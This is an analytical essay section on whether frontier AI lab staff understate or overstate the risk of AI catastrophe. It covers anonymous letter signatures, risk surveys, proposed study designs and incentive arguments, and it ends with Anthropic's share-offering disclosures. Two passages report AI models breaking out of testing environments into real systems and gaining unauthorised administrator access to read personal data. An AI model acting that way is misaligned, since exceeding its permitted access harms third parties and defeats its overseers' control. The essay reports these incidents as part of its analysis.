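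### Anonymous signatures and quieter labs

Signatories could hide their names from the public. On akrolsmir's copy of the list, 267 of 1,134 people (24%) did so, and the share varied by company. The last column of the table uses slightly later signature counts and LinkedIn staff numbers, which Andrew Trask compiled and thezvi quotes.

| Employer | Signatories on the copied list | Anonymous | Signatories as a share of staff |
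|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | No estimate |

Fear of an employer can't explain all the anonymity. Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it, yet about a quarter of the Anthropic signatories withheld their names. They may have wanted to avoid online abuse or attention from journalists.

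Google's figure is too much higher to be due to chance. Its staff may have felt less safe, particularly since OpenAI had also endorsed the letter. DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism probably explains little of the difference, because some staff apparently learned of it only in October. Andreas Kirsch had signed the letter by name, and that October he wrote that colleagues were scared to speak about AI safety. A person can feel free to sign a cautious joint letter and still be afraid to criticise a particular contract or release.

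The share of staff who signed also doesn't measure freedom to speak, since people at Anthropic may worry more about AI, or the organisers may have had more friends there. Google's figure is particularly rough because its signatories included people from its cloud business and other departments outside DeepMind.

Meta would be a useful test, since its leaders have talked about extinction much less than Anthropic's. A few of its senior staff were very blunt. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on Meta's platform for safety tests, compared facing a rogue superintelligence to a chess game in which "you will just lose". Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". But the 62 signatories are a tiny fraction of Meta's tens of thousands of employees, most of whom don't work on frontier models.

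Even less is known about xAI's staff. thezvi found the company conspicuously absent when the letter appeared, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) listed it among the signatories' employers two days later. Its staff may be less worried about AI, less connected to the organisers or more afraid to sign, and we can't tell which from a list of signatures.

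### Surveys of the chance of catastrophe

In 2021, Rob Bensinger sent an early survey to about 117 people who had worked on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 (38%) replied. He asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and the median answer was about 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was about 30%.

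These answers came from people at half a dozen organisations, so any comparison between employers would use answers from only a handful of people at each. They also predate ChatGPT and most of the growth in lab equity. They are mainly useful as evidence that many safety researchers already held alarming views before so much money was at stake.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much wider population, people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the median respondent in 2022 put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of advanced AI. Both medians were the same in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those invited.

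Extinction through loss of control is only one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The higher median presumably comes from the wording, because different respondents answered the two questions. A change in wording can therefore move the median by 5 points, about the size of the understatement in the invented example. This makes it risky to compare a survey figure with an employee's public statement. Hubinger's estimate looks close to the 10% median, but he was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while AI Impacts set no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction.

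The AI Impacts medians also combine university and company researchers, and most of the company researchers have probably never worked at a frontier lab. The response rate was low, so the medians could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to answer, or too low if they were busier and so less likely to answer.

In 2023 the research centre GovAI asked 92 experts whether labs should adopt each of 50 safety practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and 51 replied. Experts from labs agreed slightly more on average than those from universities or civil society, although the difference was not statistically significant for any single practice. We would expect the opposite if lab experts played down the need for safeguards to please their employers. But experts can agree that labs should test their models without criticising any lab for failing to do so, and they gave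 no estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Surveys inside the labs

In October 2026, Anthropic published a survey of 1,334 of its employees, about a quarter of the company, and 10,980 US adults (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the surveyed employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

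The main findings concern abilities, productivity and jobs rather than catastrophe, so they don't test whether staff understate the risk. But they show how much lab staff's beliefs can differ from other people's. Someone who expects AI to advance much faster may sincerely give a higher estimate of the risk, or may expect the same advances to help solve safety problems. Lab staff and outsiders can therefore be expected to differ even if everyone is candid.

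A much smaller internal survey matters more for specific claims. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one of the 16 never directly answered a key question about whether the model could replace them within three months. An employee may find such a question harder to answer frankly than one about extinction, because the answer can affect whether the company has to add costly safeguards. If managers can see who gave each answer, colleagues may also ask the employee to defend an inconvenient one.

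Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes an earlier AIWI poll in which most of the lab insiders who answered didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and that doubt could keep a person quiet even if they didn't fear punishment. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* states that anonymous surveys show employees are afraid of retaliation, but it uses this claim to argue for new legislation.

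AIWI has since opened a survey to staff at six companies: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to raising concerns, and all are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but also tells respondents that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey, to catch people who pretend to work at a lab. Both aims are reasonable, but noticing the contradiction might deter nervous employees, the people the survey most needs to reach.

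In 2024, TIME reported on a study by Gladstone AI, a firm advising the US government, that included concerns lab employees had shared in private interviews on condition that Gladstone didn't name them or their companies. One person complained of their lab's "lax approach to safety". This is more specific than most of what current staff have said under their own names, which is a further hint that they hold back specific claims in public. But Gladstone chose which excerpts to publish, and outsiders can't check how typical they were.

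### Why a raw difference between groups isn't enough

Suppose a survey finds that lab staff put the chance of extinction at 10% on average and academics put it at 20%. Pressure on what staff say, a selection effect, reassuring information and bias from owning equity could each produce this difference. These explanations predict different results if researchers follow the same people over time, as the next table shows for cases like this one.

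| Explanation | Gap between named and anonymous answers | What happens after someone joins a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on speech | Larger for lab staff than for outsiders | Named answers become calmer, but anonymous ones don't |
| Selection effect | The same for both groups | Neither answer changes |
| Reassuring information, or colleagues' influence | The same for both groups | Both answers become calmer |
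| Bias from owning equity | The same for both groups | Both answers become calmer |

Anonymous surveys can therefore show whether people are hiding their views, but not whether those views are right. They also can't distinguish between the last two rows. That would require comparing colleagues who see the same evidence but own very different amounts of equity.

### A study that could measure understatement

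An outside organisation could recruit safety researchers from several labs and a comparable group with no ties to any lab. Everyone would answer the same questions twice, a month apart, once anonymously and once publicly under their own name. A coin toss would decide which version each person answered first, so that news during the month wouldn't bias the comparison. The questions should include a general estimate, such as the chance of extinction by 2050, and a specific judgment, such as whether a named lab tested its last model adequately.

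Asking the same people twice makes a study of this size possible. Individual estimates of extinction risk vary widely. If their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 25 percentage points, comparing separate named and anonymous groups would take about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The total of 800 exceeds the roughly 600 people who Stephen McAleese estimated were doing technical AI safety research in 2025. If the difference between one person's two answers has a standard deviation of only 10 points, about 32 people would be enough. Comparing their gap with the gap among outsiders would take about 63 people in each group.

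The design has two weaknesses. Participants may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The organisers could check for this by comparing only people's first answers, although that needs the larger sample. Someone could also use the link between a person's two answers to identify who gave the anonymous one. A university could hold the link and publish only averages, but participants would have to trust the university.

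Some researchers would refuse to take part because they didn't want their names published, and those who refuse may be under the most pressure. The organisers should therefore report each lab's refusal rate. If 60% refused at one lab and 10% at another, those rates might be more informative than the answers.

Randomised response could help with sensitive questions, such as "Has fear of the consequences ever stopped you from publicly criticising your employer's safety work?" Each participant privately rolls a die. They answer "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, whatever the truth, and answer honestly on any other number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person's "yes" is true, but the organisers can estimate how many people would truthfully say "yes". If 40% of people say "yes", about 17% did so because they rolled a one. The other 23% come from the two thirds who answered honestly, so about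 35% of staff have kept quiet out of fear.

Researchers could also test the effect of vesting dates by asking new hires at Anthropic and OpenAI for named and anonymous risk estimates after five and seven months, because new staff wait six months for their first equity at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. If named estimates rose at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, and anonymous ones stayed level at both, the vesting date would be a likely cause. But most of a new hire's grant would still be unvested after the first vesting date, so finding no change would be weak evidence about whether equity keeps people quiet.

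## Pressures that push risk statements upward

Some critics think frontier labs and their staff exaggerate the danger of AI because alarm benefits them. They argue mainly that talk of doom advertises the labs' products as powerful, that fear of AI leads to rules that hurt smaller rivals, and that safety staff need a large danger to justify their jobs.

### Doom as advertising

Critics make this argument most often about Anthropic. The State of AI, a website about the industry, called extinction "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and said it had worked as "product differentiation". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) called the company's openness about risk "good PR" that makes it look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Quartz wrote that an essay on AI's dangers by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also read as a "positioning statement".

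Warnings about AI risk could work as a sales pitch, because AI powerful enough that it might kill everyone could presumably also do a customer's routine work. That pitch should appeal to every lab, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expressed surprise in July 2026 that public discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. He wants people to use Meta's AI as much as Dario Amodei wants them to use Anthropic's, and he evidently doesn't think fear will help.

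The other pitch is that AI is dangerous and this company is the careful one. There is better evidence that this pitch attracts people. Jacob Coxon, who later resigned with a warning, said he had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits had chosen the company because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond the same way.

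If this pitch shapes what lab staff say, they would be expected to sound alarmed about AI in general and reassuring about their own company. The response to Coxon's resignation roughly fits that pattern. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that AI could kill everyone but said that current models posed little risk, while the company pointed to its tests and safeguards. However, Hubinger quite possibly just believed both things, since he was worried about future systems.

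The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown in AI development also seems to fit the advertising theory, but there were other reasons to speak in September. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents on 1 June 2026, Amodei called for the slowdown on 12 September, and the company published the documents on 26 October. PBS notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Coxon had also resigned four days before Amodei's essay appeared.

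Leaders of other large AI companies supported Amodei's call within two days, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Their support is weak evidence of sincerity because a joint slowdown does each lab fairly little harm. If every lab slows by six months, the leading lab keeps its lead. But a lab that slows alone may lose its customers to the others, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

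Amodei's announcement of 30 November is better evidence. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up about half of it.

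A delay can still be good publicity, but Anthropic announced this one eleven days after its shares began trading. If it had wanted the delay to raise the price it got for the shares, it should have announced it before selling them. A suspicious reader might reply that the company held back bad news until it had investors' money. But that would mean the delay hurt the company, which contradicts the theory that it was advertising.

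Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, about five years before Anthropic was founded. Their concerns predate their companies' products and so weren't invented to sell them, though either man could have learned since then that talking about the danger was useful.

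### Rules that burden smaller rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules written in a company's own favour. A month later Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people seeking regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. Both men had interests of their own, since Sacks invests in start-ups and Meta had released many models for anyone to download.

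The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose a law requires audits and resident inspectors that cost every AI developer $50 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate it would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue on compliance. A challenger with annual revenue of $200 million would spend a quarter of it.

If labs raise the alarm for this reason, they should support rules that are expensive for challengers and oppose rules that restrict themselves. Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. (Anthropic did say that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.) She also cites a Politico report that the company had been quietly promoting a federal bill under which the government could block a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing more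 than 50 people. The government would rarely use that power, so it would place little burden on Anthropic.

Other proposals fit the theory badly. SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. In November he proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. Zvi Mowshowitz examined Anthropic's share-offering documents and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if that failed. Amodei was therefore asking for a limit on something his company had told investors it needed. A leading lab might still like such a limit if it stopped rivals from overtaking it.

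The theory explains companies' lobbying better than it explains their researchers' statements. One safety researcher's interview is unlikely to change a law, and any benefit to the researcher's shares would be tiny. The theory also can't explain why people with no lab shares often want much stricter rules, including bans that would put every frontier lab out of business.

### Safety jobs that depend on danger

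The investor Marc Andreessen put the third argument most bluntly in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that AI safety experts and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that people should treat their statements accordingly. Many of them would need new careers if everyone concluded that AI was harmless.

If financial incentives lead safety researchers to emphasize risk, safety staff should sound more worried than colleagues in other jobs, and many do. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take safety jobs, which could produce the same difference. Stronger evidence would be researchers becoming calmer after moving to a field where their income no longer depended on AI being dangerous.

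Some of the most prominent warnings came from people whose jobs don't depend on AI being dangerous. Coxon trained models at Anthropic and wasn't on a safety team. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, would still have work if AI turned out to be safe. Coxon also gave up his unvested shares, although people who leave with a warning can gain an audience and new work.

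A safety team's jobs are most secure when the danger it warns about is serious but the team can reduce it with a bigger budget. If the team said, "We have no idea how to solve this, and the company should stop," and the company did stop, the team would lose its employer. The pressure to emphasize risk is probably stronger at a small charity that exists only to warn about AI than at a lab, where a safety researcher who stopped worrying could move to another team and keep a similar salary.

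### What Anthropic told investors

US securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 pages of its filing, compared with 38 for SpaceX, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts about 69,800 words in the section, more than four times as many as in Meta's. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as debts and computing contracts.

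Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to state more risk rather than less, so this statement is not necessarily more honest than one in an essay. Shareholders can sue a company that left out a serious risk it knew about, but listing too many risks usually does a company little harm. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so the lawyers could hardly have left extinction out.

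The legal pressure may also have affected the company's other statements. Lansing argues that Amodei could not have denied Coxon's concerns in September when the regulator already had a draft confirming them. A chief executive in that position has a reason besides attracting customers to keep sounding worried.

Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view of the filing. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, wanted to sound like a normal company, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The sentence about existential risk does sound milder than Amodei's own estimate, because it gives no probability and presents the danger as a concern that people have raised. If the company thought fear sold shares, it probably would not have toned down the danger in this filing.

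The filing also states that four of Anthropic's own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to get administrator access and then read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Most customers would want to know whether this could happen to them, though a few might find it impressive.

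### How customers, investors and regulators responded

Anthropic itself says that alarm is bad for business. According to Lansing's extracts, it told investors that any safety controversy could be "significantly damaging", and that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors. These warnings are only modest evidence of actual harm, since companies have legal reasons to list every possible problem.

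The clearest loss came from the US government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it, but that in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. However, the dispute was about limits on how customers may use a model, so it doesn't show what a lab would lose by forecasting extinction.

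Officials have also restricted the labs' own products, so if the labs hoped that fear would bring rules only for their rivals, they were wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the five weeks before mid-July. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering documents listed the possible return of export controls and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission among the company's risks.

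Investors bought the shares despite 93 pages of risks. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might pay less because the company must balance their interests against its public mission. The sale doesn't show that the warnings raised the price, since Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast and would have attracted buyers without the warnings.

### One employee's two possible statements

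Upward and downward pressure can affect the same person. Suppose a lab employee privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 15%, and also knows that the lab cut short its tests of its latest model. The employee has $3 million of unvested equity and could make either of these statements:

- **General:** "I think there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone."
- **Specific:** "My lab cut short the tests of its latest model and may have missed a dangerous ability."

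The next table uses invented numbers. "Benefit" is what the employee thinks the attention and the respect of other researchers are worth.

| Statement | Added chance of dismissal | Expected loss of equity | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.1 percentage points | $3,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 gain |
| Specific | 10 percentage points | $300,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 loss |

An employee who cared only about money and reputation would make the general statement, perhaps rounding 15% up to 20% to sound more serious, and keep quiet about the tests. A listener would then think AI is more dangerous than the employee believes and the lab is more careful than the employee knows it to be. The listener might also assume that someone willing to say 20% in public would mention a problem with the tests.

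The pattern has exceptions. A general claim can hurt the speaker if it comes with a demand to close their lab. Companies also publish specific failures, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their models' break-ins. But a company that reports its own failure chooses the date and wording and can describe the remedy in the same announcement, while an employee who reveals the same failure without permission may be fired.

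### Correcting a stated probability

The employee above gives an estimate of 20% but believes 15%. A reader who suspects lab staff of understatement and adds 10 percentage points to every estimate would get 30%, twice what the employee believes. Halving the estimate to correct for hype would give 10%, which is too low.

The table below shows four imaginary people who all publicly put the risk at 20%. Each person's private estimate is 20%, minus the points upward pressure added, plus the points downward pressure removed.

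| Speaker | Points added | Points removed | Private belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity researcher seeking a grant to study extinction | 8 | 2 | 14% |
| Retired professor with no ties to a lab | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Chief executive who warns often but has nervous investors | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| Engineer who doesn't want to seem strange to colleagues | 0 | 12 | 32% |

The reader sees only the 20%. The speaker's job gives a slight hint about the direction of the pressure but not its size, and for the chief executive even the direction is unclear. Adjusting the 20% would be justified if someone had measured how public and anonymous answers to the same question differ among similar people. Without that measurement, it is more honest to keep the figure as stated and be less certain about what the speaker believes.

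Evidence about a particular speaker can support a stronger conclusion. If an engineer put the risk at 30% in a forum post before joining a lab, now says 20%, and can't explain the change, their private estimate may well still be closer to 30%.
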